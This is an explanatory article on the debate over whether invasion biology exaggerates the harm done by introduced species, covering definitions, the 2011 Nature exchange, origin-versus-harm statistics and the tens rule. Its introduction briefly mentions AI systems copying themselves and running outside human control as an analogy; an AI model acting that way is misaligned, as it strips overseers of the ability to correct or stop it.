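# Does Invasion Biology Exaggerate Harm? The Dispute Within Ecology and Its Bearing on Alarm About Rogue AI

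## What is invasion biology, and what do its critics dispute?

Invasion biology is the study of introduced species (also called non-native, alien or exotic), which people have moved, on purpose or by accident, outside their native range. A species' native range is the area it occupied without human transport. Biologists in the field ask how introduced species travel, why some settle and spread, and how they affect the plants, animals and people already there. The famous cases are harmful ones, such as the brown tree snake, which killed off many of Guam's native birds, and the zebra mussel, which clogs water pipes in North America.

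Since the 1990s a minority of ecologists, joined by some philosophers and journalists, has argued that invasion biologists treat cases like these as typical, judge species by where they come from, overstate the damage, and write about it in the language of war. Defenders of the field answer that there is good evidence of the damage, that a species' origin helps predict it, and that waiting for proof is expensive. The dispute also matters outside ecology, because some writers on artificial intelligence use invasive species as a model for what might happen if AI systems copied themselves and kept running outside human control. If invasion biologists have overstated the harm, the comparison gives less reason for alarm about AI.

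### From transport to spread

Botanists used to describe invasions by the barriers a plant has to cross, while zoologists described them by the stages an animal passes through. Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues (2011), in *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, combined the two schemes into one sequence of four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread.

Transport means that people carry an organism over a geographical barrier, such as an ocean, that it would not have crossed alone. Introduction means that it gets out of captivity or cultivation, which most house plants never do. Many species are never kept in captivity or cultivated at all, such as marine animals that travel in ships' ballast water.

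Establishment is harder. Individuals have to survive in the new place and reproduce, and the population has to sustain itself over several generations. If its long-run growth rate is negative, it will die out even if some of its members breed. Success also depends partly on chance and on the number of individuals released, which ecologists call "propagule pressure". A species that fails at a site once may succeed there on a later attempt, as starlings did in New York.

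Spread repeats the business of establishment again and again, usually in places less and less like the point of arrival. Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues (2025), in *The spread of non-native species*, write it as an equation:

$$n_{x,t+1} = \int_{E} f(n_{y,t})\,k(y,x)\,dy$$

The left side is the population at place $x$ in the next time step. Inside the integral, $f$ gives the recruits that the population at another place $y$ produces, and $k(y,x)$ is the probability that they move from $y$ to $x$. Summing over every place $y$ gives the new population at $x$. Movement alone does not count as spread in this formula, because seeds that land but do not grow contribute nothing to the next time step.

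In the simplest picture, range expansion starts slowly, in a lag phase, then speeds up and levels off as suitable habitat fills. The pace varies a lot even within one species. House sparrows advanced by 6 to more than 100 kilometres a year in Australia, and by an average of 17 in the United States. Some species spread and then collapse, a pattern ecologists call boom and bust.

Most species that people introduce to new regions never become invasive. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues, 2020) cites a database of bird introductions between 1500 and 2000 that covers 971 species, of which 37% established themselves. The true figure may be lower, because failed releases probably leave fewer records than successful ones. The paper also reports that about 14,000 plant species have an established population somewhere outside their native range, and that an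 estimated 2,500 of these, or roughly 18%, have become invasive. The percentage would be smaller if it were based on all the plant species that people have ever carried abroad.

### Two meanings of "invasive"

How many of those 2,500 plants do any harm? The number alone cannot settle it, because biologists use "invasive" in two ways.

Under the spread definition, an invasive species is an introduced species that has established itself and is spreading rapidly over substantial distances. Blackburn and colleagues use this definition and deliberately leave out harm. A species can do damage without establishing itself, and they give the example of a single fox that reached Garden Island in Western Australia. Biologists also regard some widespread species as benign, although Blackburn and colleagues suspect that in most such cases nobody has looked hard enough for harm.

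Under the harm definition, an invasive species is an introduced species that spreads and damages nature, the economy or human health. Law and policy tend to use this definition. Pyšek and colleagues list the Convention on Biological Diversity, the World Trade Organization and the International Union for Conservation of Nature as supporters, and the European Union included harm in its 2014 regulation on invasive species. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) likewise classes an established species as invasive where studies have found evidence of negative impacts.

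Invasion biologists disagree about which definition to use. In *Logical fallacies and invasion biology*, Guiaşu and Tindale (2018), who side with the critics, describe Young and Larson's survey of 422 invasion biologists, all reviewers for the journal *Biological Invasions*. Support for the two definitions was almost equal. 37% agreed that "invasive" should carry no suggestion of negative environmental impact, and 46% disagreed.

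The choice of definition changes what the sentence "invasive species are harmful" means. Suppose 40 introduced species are spreading on an island and 10 of them do damage. Under the spread definition, the island has 40 invasive species, and the sentence is false of 30 of them. Under the harm definition, it has 10, and we can know the sentence is true of all of them without studying the island, because harm is part of what "invasive" means.

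The harm definition is still useful to a government drafting an import ban, which needs a word for the species worth banning. Under that definition every invasive species is harmful, but a writer goes wrong by assuming the same of species that merely spread or come from elsewhere. Species that spread faster may not do more harm. *A review of the critics of invasion biology* (Cassini, 2020) cites a 2006 test by Ricciardi and Cohen that found no correlation between an introduced species' invasiveness and its impact on native biodiversity. The test covered plants, mammals, fishes, invertebrates, amphibians and reptiles.

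According to Cassini, the philosopher Mark Sagoff argues that the word "harm" can also make the reasoning circular. If ecologists count any significant change that an introduced species causes as damage, then introduced species harm ecosystems by definition. Every species eats something and takes up room, so every arrival changes something. Invasion biologists have partly accepted this point. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of biological invasions*, use "impact" for any measurable change, whether negative, neutral or positive, and acknowledge that deciding which impacts are significant is "inherently subjective".

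They also want to stop using impact as the main test of invasiveness, partly because nobody has assessed the impact of many species and partly because pollution, climate change and habitat loss often act at the same time. Soto and colleagues (2024), in *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science*, also propose separating the two. They would call a population "invasive" if it is spreading rapidly or has recently done so, and would record its impact separately. This would remove the first circle but leave the term somewhat vague, since biologists have no widely accepted threshold for how much movement counts as spread. The dispute over the word also divides biologists differently from the larger dispute. Mark Davis, who became the best-known critic of judging species by origin, argued in 2001 with Ken Thompson that impact belongs in the definition.

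### How the field formed

Botanists distinguished native plants from foreign ones long before anyone spoke of invaders. John Henslow, the Cambridge botanist who taught Charles Darwin, codified the distinction in 1835. Hewett Cottrell Watson then borrowed from the English common law on the status of persons, as the University of Bristol's *Meditation Two* recounts, and divided plants into natives, denizens, colonists and aliens. These categories served mostly to decide which plants belonged to the true British flora. Preston (2009), in *'native' and 'alien'*, still defends this use of the terms as factual descriptions of how an organism came to be where it is, and wants biologists to separate them from judgements about which species deserve conservation.

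The tone changed in 1958, when the British ecologist Charles Elton warned of "ecological explosions" in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* and called for the protection of native diversity. Biologists now treat the book as the field's founding text, but little followed for about two decades. In the 1980s the international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) ran a programme on invasions, and its published volumes drew in a new generation of researchers. Guiaşu and Tindale date the field's rapid growth to the early 1990s, and its own journal, *Biological Invasions*, first appeared in 1999. Objections came at about the same time. Peretti (1998) warned in *Nativism and Nature* that conservation biology had a bias against alien species, possibly rooted in xenophobia.

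The field's largest product so far is a report from IPBES, the intergovernmental panel that assesses biodiversity for its member governments. In 2019 the panel named invasive alien species as one of five main direct causes of change in nature, along with land and sea use, direct exploitation, climate change and pollution. Governments then asked for a separate assessment because of this finding, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. Eighty-six experts from 49 countries spent about four years on IPBES's *Thematic Assessment Report on Invasive Alien Species and their Control* (2023), which draws on more than 13,000 references. Governments approved its summary in Bonn in September 2023. The report synthesizes research, so its conclusions can be only as representative as the studies biologists chose to do.

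### The exchange of 2011

By 2011 the critics had been publishing for more than a decade with little effect on the mainstream. That June, Davis, an ecologist at Macalester College in Minnesota, and 18 co-authors published a two-page comment in *Nature* titled "Don't judge species on their origins". The comment was hard to dismiss because several of the co-authors were eminent ecologists.

Davis and colleagues argued that dividing species into native and alien had become less and less useful to conservation and was starting to do harm. They wrote that being native doesn't show that a species is well adapted or has good effects. For example, scientists suspected the mountain pine beetle, a native insect, of killing more trees than any other insect in North America. They also held that data did not support many of the claims behind the public's fear of introduced species, that introductions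 have almost always raised the number of species in a region, and that advocates had relied on military metaphors and exaggerated warnings. As a result, they argued, agencies had spent heavily on fighting plants that did little harm, such as tamarisk shrubs in the American West. Since climate change and land use are changing ecosystems anyway, they wanted managers to accept "novel ecosystems", which mix long-established and newly arrived species, and to set priorities by what each species does.

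They also conceded that avian malaria, which probably reached Hawaii with birds that settlers brought in, has killed off more than half of the islands' native bird species, and that zebra mussels have cost American utilities and power companies hundreds of millions of dollars. They said outright that conservationists should continue to fight the serious problems and that governments should continue trying to keep potentially harmful species out.

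Daniel Simberloff, an ecologist at the University of Tennessee, and 140 others (2011) replied in July with a letter titled *Non-natives*. They accused Davis and colleagues of attacking "two straw men". The first was that conservation biologists oppose species simply for being introduced. The signatories replied that most oppose only species that threaten ecosystems, habitats or other species, and that managers have to rank targets by impact anyway because money is scarce. The second was that the field ignores the benefits of introduced species, to which they replied that nobody tries to eradicate wheat.

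In the letter, the signatories also warned that it is risky to declare an introduced species harmless, because some do severe harm only decades after they arrive and others have subtle effects, for instance through the soil, that go on to alter a whole ecosystem. Their example of delayed harm was the Brazilian pepper shrub in Florida, for which they cited a 1986 chapter by J. J. Ewel, who had since become one of Davis's co-authors. They thought managers had reason to watch a species carefully if the plant community had no evolutionary experience of it. They also thought Davis and colleagues were too pessimistic about removing introduced species. Both sides cited the Galápagos Islands, where Davis and colleagues counted 4 successes in 30 planned plant eradications since 1996 and the signatories counted 27 invasive species eradicated. The figures need not conflict, because the larger one is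 not restricted to plants or to that period.

Judging from the Young and Larson survey, the attitude that Davis and colleagues attacked was only partly a straw man. Asked whether exotic species are "an unnatural, undesirable component of the biota and environment", 37% of the invasion biologists agreed and 34% disagreed. So the attitude was common in the field but was not the consensus. A scientist can also dislike introduced species in general and still rank them by impact when the budget is small.

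Ecologists on neither list of signatories were also divided. Jacquelyn Gill, who studies ecosystems of the distant past, sided with Davis in *Why I was not one of the 141 scientists who objected* (2011), a post on the blog The Contemplative Mammoth. Gill argued that ecosystems have always changed, so choosing one moment as the state to restore is a value judgement, however much science goes into the restoration. A commenter disagreed, arguing that land managers have to decide early, with little information, while control is still cheap, and that they treat origin as one risk factor among many.

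The two camps' stated positions are close. Both would fight the zebra mussel and leave wheat alone, and both say that impact should set priorities. They disagree about the many introduced species that nobody has studied. Davis and colleagues would not hold a species' origin against it without evidence of harm, whereas Simberloff and colleagues consider its recent introduction from elsewhere some reason for suspicion.

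### Four questions in one quarrel

The exchange combined several questions that need different kinds of evidence, and a person can agree with the critics on one and the defenders on another.

**Does origin matter?** Answering this requires comparing how often introduced and native species cause trouble. The native pine beetle and the introduced zebra mussel show only that both kinds can be destructive. Some critics go further than Davis and reject the category of nativeness itself. The historian Matthew Chew and the philosopher Andrew Hamilton observe in *The Rise and Fall of Biotic Nativeness* (2011) that many policies invoke nativeness to justify intervening in ecosystems, and they consider the label uninformative and even deceptive.

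How often introduced species do harm and how much harm they do are separate quantities, but people on both sides tend to argue as if one determined the other. The share of introduced species that are harmful (the base rate) may be low while the total damage is enormous, because a few species do nearly all of it. Avian malaria, for example, is a single disease that has done great damage to Hawaii's native birds. The claims that most introduced species are harmless and that introduced species have been a disaster for island birds may both be true.

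**Does the language distort the science?** Words like "invader" and "alien" might bias what researchers study and what the public will fund. Peretti suspects that concern about non-native species has xenophobic roots. Even if that is correct, it would explain why people hold the belief without changing the number of bird species that have gone extinct. Neutral vocabulary wouldn't guarantee a fair count of the harm either.

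When people should act against an introduced species depends on the evidence of harm and the consequences of mistakes. Eradication is easiest when a population is small, which is usually before anyone has measured its effects. Someone who believes that only a few introduced species are dangerous could therefore still favour strict border controls, if nobody can identify those few in advance. Guiaşu and Tindale think this reasoning would justify too many restrictions. They discuss a proposal by Ruesink and colleagues to keep non-native species out of the United States until they are known to be safe. Ruesink and colleagues admit that nobody can accurately predict the outcome of every introduction, so Guiaşu and Tindale argue that no species could ever meet this standard.

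## Does a species' origin predict how much harm it does?

Critics and defenders disagree mainly about introduced species whose impact nobody has measured. A manager who has to guess whether an unstudied beetle will do harm can learn something from the fact that it came from another continent only if introduced species do more harm, on average, than native ones.

Critics think that a species' effects depend on its traits and surroundings, and that the word "introduced" describes only how it arrived. *Invasive species denialism* (Boltovskoy, Sylvester and Paolucci, 2018) describes a New Zealand study in which Suárez-Jiménez and colleagues compared the small animals living on eight species of brown seaweed, one of which, *Undaria pinnatifida*, is introduced. Seaweeds with simple shapes, including *Undaria* and several of the natives, supported fewer animals than those with complex shapes, and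 origin made no difference.

Defenders answer that how an organism got somewhere can affect what it does there, because species that live together adapt to one another. Birds may have adapted to the local snakes over thousands of generations but have no such history with a snake that arrived by ship. Ecologists call this lack of adaptation "prey naiveté", and *On lethal and nonlethal impacts of native, alien and intraguild predators* (Salo, 2009) describes three levels of it. Prey may fail to recognise the new predator as a threat, recognise it but respond in the wrong way (for instance by freezing in front of a hunter that tracks by smell), or respond correctly but be overwhelmed anyway. Plants can likewise be naive about new herbivores, and animals about new diseases.

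Kuebbing, Simberloff and Lockwood point out in *Species Origins DO Matter!* that introduced species often escape their old predators, parasites and competitors and go on to reach huge numbers. One of their examples is cheatgrass in the western United States, which fuels more frequent and intense fires. These fires favour cheatgrass over the native grasses, so its population grows further.

However, the newcomer has never met the local predators either, and it may be bad at catching the local prey. So the evolutionary argument doesn't show that an average arrival will do harm. The argument is stronger for established species, because many of the arrivals that fared worse than the local species will have died out.

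### Counting troublesome plants

In *The natives are restless, but not often and mostly when disturbed*, Simberloff, Souza and colleagues (2012) directly compared introduced and native plants in the United States. They searched 40 journals for papers from 1900 to 2007 on plants spreading in the country, in separate searches for introduced and native species. They counted a plant as invasive if a paper described it as having an impact, such as replacing a native species or changing an important property of the ecosystem, even if no measurements supported the description. They excluded papers that called a plant invasive only because it was not native.

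The search found 323 introduced plant species that are invasive and 53 native ones. A separate list from the University of Georgia and the country's pest plant councils had 424 introduced species, with broad overlap, and the researchers settled on 350 as a rough estimate. The gap is wider relative to the size of each group. The United States has more than 18,100 native plant species but at most about 3,000 introduced ones that sustain themselves without human help. About 12% of the introduced species are therefore invasive, compared with less than 0.3% of the natives, a ratio of about 40.

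Simberloff and colleagues count 39 of the 53 natives as having become invasive after people changed their environment. Half of all the natives spread after people altered the pattern of fires, usually by putting them out. Junipers moved into western grasslands this way, with help from grazing livestock. Only nine native species invaded anywhere without human involvement, excluding ordinary succession, in which one kind of vegetation gradually replaces another. By comparison, 118 introduced plants invade undisturbed American forests. The critics are therefore right that setting matters, at least for natives, but introduced plants seem to depend on it less.

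Fresh water shows a similar pattern with a smaller ratio. In North America and Europe, about 5% of established introduced fishes, water plants and larger invertebrates (excluding insects) are pests, meaning they interfere with industry, recreation or human health, compared with 0.9% of native species. In North America, about 9% of the species introduced from other continents are pests, but under 2% of those that people have moved within the continent are, as we would expect if unfamiliarity were the cause. In Europe, the difference between these two groups is not statistically significant.

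### Relative and absolute risk

Invented numbers can show what a ratio of 40 does and doesn't imply. In a country with 1,000 established introduced species and 20,000 natives, the ratio would be 40 if 10% of the introduced species and 0.25% of the natives became pests.

| | Pests | Not pests | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Introduced | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Native | 50 | 19,950 | 20,000 |

The absolute risk for a group is the share of its members that become pests. The relative risk is one group's share divided by the other's:

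$$\frac{P(\text{pest}\mid\text{introduced})}{P(\text{pest}\mid\text{native})} = \frac{0.10}{0.0025} = 40$$

Introduced species make up under 5% of the flora and fauna but two-thirds of the pests, and an introduced species is 40 times as likely as a native to be a pest. Yet 90% of introduced species are not pests, and a third of the pests are native. Defenders can cite the first set of figures and critics the second, though both describe the same country. Either set can mislead, because a typical introduced species is not a pest, but origin still helps predict which species are.

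Someone who treated all 1,000 introduced species as pests would be wrong about 900 of them and would still miss the 50 native pests. Someone who ignored origin would have to search 21,000 species for 150 pests, with no reason to start with the 1,000 introduced species, which include most of the pests. Origin is therefore a reason to check a species sooner here, but poor evidence of whether a particular species is a pest.

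This also bears on what Simberloff and colleagues concluded. They write that the advice to ignore origins when managing species has no substantial evidence behind it, and a 40-fold difference in risk supports them. But by their own figures, nearly nine in ten self-sustaining introduced plants have no record of invading. (How far such shares hold up for introduced species in general is a matter for the next section.)

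### How solid is the factor of 40?

The calculation leaves out introductions that failed. Suppose the 1,000 established species in the invented country came from 10,000 that people brought in. The 100 pests are then 1% of all introductions, and the relative risk drops from 40 to 4. Simberloff and colleagues defend the narrower comparison by arguing that natives, too, are mostly self-sustaining, whereas many garden and crop plants survive only because people look after them. The right number depends on the decision. A customs officer deciding whether to admit a new species should use the rate among all introductions, because the species may never establish itself, while a park manager who has found it breeding should use the rate among established species.

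The effect of counting failed introductions also varies between groups. Simberloff and colleagues cite Jeschke and Strayer's finding that about half of the freshwater fish, mammal and bird species moved between Europe and North America established populations, so counting the failures would only halve the risk for those animals. The effect could be much larger for plants, but nobody knows how many plant species people have brought to the United States.

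A harder problem is that the count measures what ecologists reported, which depends partly on what they expected to find. Simberloff and colleagues themselves describe the plants as "perceived as invasive". If ecologists in the invented country had noticed only a quarter of the harmful natives, the true rate of harm among natives would be 1% and the relative risk among established species would be 10. Including the failed introductions would then make the two groups' rates of harm equal. Nothing shows that the real bias is that large, and ecologists may also have missed harm by introduced species, as Richardson and Ricciardi argue in *Misleading criticisms of invasion science* (2013).

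Simberloff and colleagues anticipated the objection about bias and replied that their two searches returned similar numbers of papers, 825 and 711, so researchers had not greatly neglected natives. This reply is weak because only 68 of the 711 papers were about native plants that somebody regarded as invasive, and the total is little evidence of how hard ecologists had looked for damage by natives. They also replied that researchers study what people see as a problem, and that people more often see introduced plants that way. This assumes that people judge both groups by the same standard, which the critics doubt.

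Boltovskoy and colleagues give an example of a changing standard. Ecologists had long assumed that smooth cordgrass was native to the Atlantic coast of South America, and they valued it highly. In 2015, Bortolus, Carlton and Schwindt questioned whether it was native and suggested that it had altered the coast catastrophically. A defender of invasion biology could answer that the new information was relevant, since it implied that people had mistaken an altered coast for the original. Even so, the plant would have been reclassified from beneficial to harmful without any new observation of what it does.

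The gap also depends on which outcome ecologists count. Thompson and colleagues counted about 160 native and 30 introduced plant species that had recently expanded their ranges in the Netherlands. Simberloff and colleagues divide these counts by the number of species in each group and get 13 to 16% for natives and 6 to 14% for introduced plants, which they call "little if any difference". Ricciardi and Cohen showed in *The invasiveness of an introduced species does not predict its impact* (2007) that spread is a poor guide to damage, but some data support critics who say that natives spread as readily as introduced species.

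The species count probably understates the difference in one respect, because it gives a shrub spreading into a single prairie the same weight as cheatgrass, which infests at least 15 million hectares of the United States. Nearly all the reports of native invasions that Simberloff and colleagues found were local.

Native plants may also be an unfair comparison group. People chose most of the introduced plants that became invasive, and they tended to choose fast-growing species that grow well in full sun. The 18,100 natives include every slow-growing and rare plant in the country. Perhaps origin predicts harm only because a larger share of introduced plants have weedy traits. In that case, Davis could be right that origin doesn't cause the harm, and Simberloff could still be right that it predicts harm. A manager who knows only a plant's origin should still use it, but one who also knows how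 the plant grows might find that origin adds little.

Richardson and Ricciardi cite work by Callaway and colleagues which found that the knapweed *Acroptilon repens* suppresses neighbouring native plants more strongly where it is introduced than where it is native. Since its traits are roughly the same in both places, the difference has to come from the setting, perhaps because plants in the introduced range are not used to the knapweed. This comparison is a better test of the evolutionary argument than any count of pests, though it concerns one plant that ecologists already knew to be a problem.

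### Comparing effects on prey

Field experiments avoid the problem of labels, because researchers can remove a predator and measure the effect on its prey. In 2007, Salo and four co-authors pooled 80 such experiments on predatory mammals and birds, 45 of which were replicated. Introduced predators had twice the effect of native ones.

Much of this result came from Australia, where introduced predators consistently had large effects. *Alien predators are more dangerous than native predators* (2007), a statement from the University of New South Wales, describes the case of the bettong, a small marsupial. By the 1970s the only surviving mainland bettongs lived in pockets of forest in Western Australia, where foxes were still eating them. Bettong numbers rose more than 20-fold after an intensive programme of fox control.

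Salo suggests several reasons why Australia stands out. Its marsupials had evolved in isolation from placental carnivores such as foxes and cats, and habitat loss had confined many marsupials to small refuges. Researchers there can also remove foxes cheaply with the poison 1080, which many native herbivores tolerate because many local plants produce it. Such experiments are expensive elsewhere, and the data contained no mainland experiments on introduced predators outside Australia. Salo sees some evidence that the greater impact extends beyond Australia, but the doubled average is not a safe estimate for a case such as a European predator introduced to North America.

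Salo's wider review of 113 removal experiments complicates the comparison. Removing a single native predator species often did nothing for the prey, probably because the remaining predators ate the animals it would have eaten. Removing several native species at once did help, as did removing just one introduced predator, which had a large benefit. An experiment on one native predator can therefore make predation by natives look mild, even if the natives together kill a great many prey. It still indicates what a manager would gain by removing one species, which is usually the practical question.

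Paolucci, MacIsaac and Ricciardi (2013), in *Origin matters*, cast a wider net. They took papers from 2010 and 2011 on any animal that eats native plants or animals, on land or in water, and kept the 62 that gave usable numbers. For each they calculated

$$R = \ln\left(\frac{X_{\text{with}}}{X_{\text{without}}}\right)$$

where $X_{\text{with}}$ is the abundance of the prey (or the plants) in the presence of the consumer and $X_{\text{without}}$ is the abundance in its absence. Zero means no effect, and a negative number means fewer prey. Across 73 of these values, the average for introduced consumers was 2.4 times the average for natives.

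Because $R$ is a logarithm, a 2.4-fold difference in it does not mean that introduced consumers eat 2.4 times as much. On continents, the average $R$ was −0.895 for introduced consumers and −0.315 for natives. This means prey were about 41% as abundant with an introduced consumer as with none, and about 73% as abundant with a native one. Ecologists had generally expected newcomers to do less damage on mainlands than on islands, yet the difference on mainlands was large. Paolucci and colleagues found no significant difference between islands and fresh waters on the one hand and continents and seas on the other.

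Some of the data are sparse, however. Only 4 of the values for native consumers come from fresh water, and only 3 of those for introduced consumers come from the sea. When Paolucci and colleagues excluded field surveys and kept only experiments, the averages were −1.018 and −0.527. The gap was still large but no longer statistically significant, perhaps because there were fewer studies. Only three studies measured native and introduced consumers in the same system, so most of the comparison is between different animals eating different prey in different places.

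Vertebrates also made up 78% of the introduced consumers but only 22% of the natives, which would distort the result if vertebrates eat more heavily than invertebrates. Paolucci and colleagues doubt this, since introduced invertebrates had a slightly larger average effect than introduced vertebrates. But that check does not show whether native vertebrates have larger effects than native invertebrates. The evidence from Britain has a similar problem. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Predation on Animal Prey Abundance* offers some support for the view that non-native predators have a greater impact there, but warns that it found very few studies of abundant native predators such as foxes and large raptors. Including them might raise the native average.

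Even a reliable difference in $R$ would not show a difference in harm, because an introduced insect that destroys a weed scores the same as one that destroys a rare orchid. Boltovskoy and colleagues make this point about *Origin matters*, which shares an author, Paolucci, with their own paper. They write that *Origin matters* aimed to find which consumers are more likely to change a community, without asking whether the species eaten were valued or a nuisance, and they complain that later writers cited the result as evidence of ecological and economic damage. Concluding that an effect is harmful requires a further argument about the prey, though only a short one if the prey is a native species that people want to conserve.

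### Large herbivores

The best evidence for the critics comes from large plant-eating mammals such as cattle, deer and bison. Lundgren, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *Functional traits—not nativeness—shape the effects of large mammalian herbivores on plant communities*, combined 3,995 measurements of plant abundance and diversity from 221 studies. They found no evidence that native and introduced herbivores differed in their effects, or that it mattered whether the plants and animals had evolved together or whether the animal was unlike those already present.

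Body size and diet did matter. Larger animals and those that eat vegetation in bulk tended to increase plant diversity. In Aarhus University's *Large native herbivores aren't better for local plants than introduced species*, Jens-Christian Svenning, who co-wrote the study, compares bison, cattle and water buffalo to lawn mowers because they put equal pressure on every plant. Goats and deer pick out the plants they like, and those plants may decline or disappear locally. A manager worried about rare plants would therefore learn more from the width of an animal's mouth than from whether the animal is native.

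This conflicts with earlier work. Paolucci and colleagues found that the extra effect of introduced consumers was no smaller for herbivores than for predators. They also cite a 2006 analysis by Parker and colleagues, in which native herbivores held back introduced plants while introduced herbivores helped them. Lundgren and colleagues looked for the pattern Parker's team found, but did not see it in large mammals. Their dataset is much larger but covers a narrower group of animals, so both results could be right if insects, snails and rodents have different effects from cattle.

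Svenning thinks large animals are a special case in some ways, since they range widely and tend to have broad diets. He also says that many introduced species have undesirable effects. Lundgren likewise argues against extrapolating to all introduced species, and it would be risky to extrapolate from water buffalo to tree snakes or fungi. But the herbivore result does rule out a general law that species do more harm because they are introduced.

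No such law has emerged for other groups of species either. Boltovskoy and colleagues sorted earlier syntheses by their conclusions. Eight found that introduced species have stronger or more harmful effects than natives, six found positive effects or no support for the alleged harm, and thirteen found that the effects depend on the circumstances. The tally is crude because it counts a synthesis of a few dozen cases the same as one of several hundred, and some entries, such as one on how zebra mussels and their relatives change lakes and rivers, did not compare introduced species with natives at all. But the tally shows that *Origin matters* and *The natives are restless*, which defenders often cite together, are only part of the literature.

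### How unfamiliar is the newcomer?

If some introduced species are so destructive because the natives have never dealt with anything like them, then a species' origin is only a rough measure of how unfamiliar it is. Origin would predict harm well only where the newcomer doesn't resemble a resident species. Ricciardi and Atkinson tested this in 2004 by comparing introduced species in several lakes, rivers and seas. Those that displaced natives were more likely to belong to genera not already present there. Because the test compared only introduced species, it avoided the problem of finding fair native controls.

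Shellfish provide more direct evidence. Many snails and mussels change their bodies or behaviour when they detect a predator. *Evidence of weaker phenotypic plasticity by prey to novel cues* pools 274 results on such responses. On a scale where zero means no response, the average was 1.013 for familiar native predators and 0.246 for introduced ones, about a quarter as strong. The introduced predators were just three species, two crabs and a starfish, so this is good evidence that naiveté exists but weaker evidence of how common it is. A weak response also does not necessarily lead to a falling population.

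Living with one predator can prepare animals for a similar one they have never met. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* describes an island where Pacific rats had lived for about 3,000 years before black rats arrived. The island's skinks, which are small lizards, avoided the black rats. Pacific rats were also introduced, so one introduced species may have prepared the skinks for another. Someone predicting harm only from whether a species is native or introduced would expect the same harm from both rats.

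Experience with predators can also change quickly. Some animals have lost the ability to recognise predators after only 130 years without them, and others have recovered it within a generation when their old predators returned. The risk that an introduced predator poses should therefore fall with time, if its prey survive long enough to adapt. Salo thinks that in many cases the prey did not survive that long.

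## What share of introduced species are harmful, and is the evidence skewed?

Introduced species could be 40 times as likely as native species to become pests, yet most could still be harmless. The share that does harm is therefore a separate question, and ecologists disagree about how to count both the harmful species and the total. The number of harmful species depends on what counts as harm and whether anyone has looked for it. The total, as before, can include all introduced species or only the established ones.

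### The tens rule

For many years the usual answer was about 1%. Mark Williamson and two co-authors proposed it in papers of 1986 and 1996, as part of the SCOPE programme, and ecologists came to call it the tens rule. About 10% of introduced species establish themselves, and about 10% of those become invasive:

$$0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.01$$

Writers quote the rule either as 1% of all introductions or as 10% of established species, and the two are easy to mix up. Applying the 1% to established species makes invasions look ten times rarer than the rule implies.

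The rule was also based on few cases. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, point out that the original analysis focused on small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia. Their database has 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive ones. The share of established plants that are invasive is 31% if the first figure includes the invasive plants and 24% if it doesn't, well above 10% in both cases.

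Animals fit the tens rule no better. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found that both groups succeed far more often than the rule predicts. Jeschke and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence for six hypotheses about invasions and found that the tens rule was among the three with the weakest support.

Defenders of the field now reject the tens rule as much too low. *Systematic and persistent bias against invasion science* (Simberloff, Bortolus and colleagues, 2024) calls it a zombie idea that people keep citing despite abundant evidence against it. The paper cites Jarić and Cvijanović's *The Tens Rule in Invasion Biology*, whose subtitle asks whether the rule measures true impact or our lack of knowledge. According to Simberloff and colleagues, mainstream invasion scientists hesitate to name the share of introduced species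 that do harm but agree that it far exceeds 1%. The only example they give is a rough estimate of 50% for vertebrates, from Jeschke and Pyšek (2018).

It is unclear what the 50% is a share of. The tens rule applies its 10% twice, once to establishment and once to invasion. If the 50% works the same way, half of introduced vertebrates establish themselves and half of those become invasive, so 25% of introduced vertebrates become invasive. And if "invasive" means spreading, that 25% includes species that spread without doing harm.

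### Counting documented harm

The broadest count of harmful species comes from the IPBES report, which uses the harm definition of "invasive". IPBES's *Messages from the summary for policymakers*, a factsheet on the report, gives more than 37,000 established introduced species worldwide and more than 3,500 with documented negative impacts:

$$\frac{3{,}500}{37{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

The share differs a good deal between groups.

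| Group | Species with documented harm | Share of the group's established species |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plants | 1,061 | 6% |
| Invertebrates | 1,852 | 22% |
| Vertebrates | 461 | 14% |
| Microbes | 141 | 11% |

(The percentages for the four groups imply a total of about 31,000 established species. With that denominator the overall share would be 11%.)

Roughly nine in ten established introduced species have no documented harm. This is close to what the tens rule predicts for established species, even though defenders of invasion biology reject the rule and often cite the IPBES report. Counting failed introductions would further lower the share with documented harm. Among vertebrates, which are only about a tenth of the total, that share is 14%, well below 50%.

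For plants alone, the published figures are 6% from IPBES, about 12% from the American lists in the previous section, 18% from the worldwide totals of Pyšek and colleagues, and 24 to 31% from Pfadenhauer and Bradley's database. These sources cover different regions and use different standards for calling a plant invasive, so no single figure deserves much confidence.

### Why the count may be too low

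Nobody has assessed most introduced species for any impact, as Simberloff and colleagues acknowledge. The 9.5% calculation treats all of these species as harmless, so it gives a minimum if the documented cases are sound. IPBES also considers its counts of invasive species probably too low. Kumschick and colleagues (2015) concede that research on impacts has covered a limited number of species, regions and environments.

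Simberloff and colleagues argue that estimates of the harmful share have risen as research has grown, and they expect studies of other species to reveal more unexpected harm. Ecologists have learned to look for subtle damage, such as a nitrogen-fixing plant changing an ecosystem by fertilising its soil. Simberloff and colleagues also mention delayed harm and species thought to be native that turn out to have been introduced, like the South American cordgrass.

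They add that a vast number of introduced species in the oceans go unreported. The total harm may therefore be larger than recorded, but the effect on the share that are harmful is unclear, because unreported species are also missing from the count of all introduced species.

The true share could be well above 9.5% if ecologists have assessed only some of the established species. Suppose, for illustration, that they had assessed a fifth of the 37,000, or 7,400. The 3,500 harmful species would then be 47% of those assessed. The true share would also be 47% if the other 29,600 were harmful at the same rate, and 9.5% if none of them were harmful. Assuming the same rate is reasonable if ecologists choose species at random. The more they start with the species that look worst, the closer the true share would be to 9.5%.

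### Why the count may be misleading

The count can also make harm look more common than it is in any one place. A species can enter a worldwide list because of what it does in a single region, while its populations elsewhere have no known effects. *Biological invasions are a population-level rather than a species-level phenomenon* (2024) analysed time series for freshwater invertebrates in Europe and found substantial variation in abundance trends and speed of spread, among populations of the same species as well as between species.

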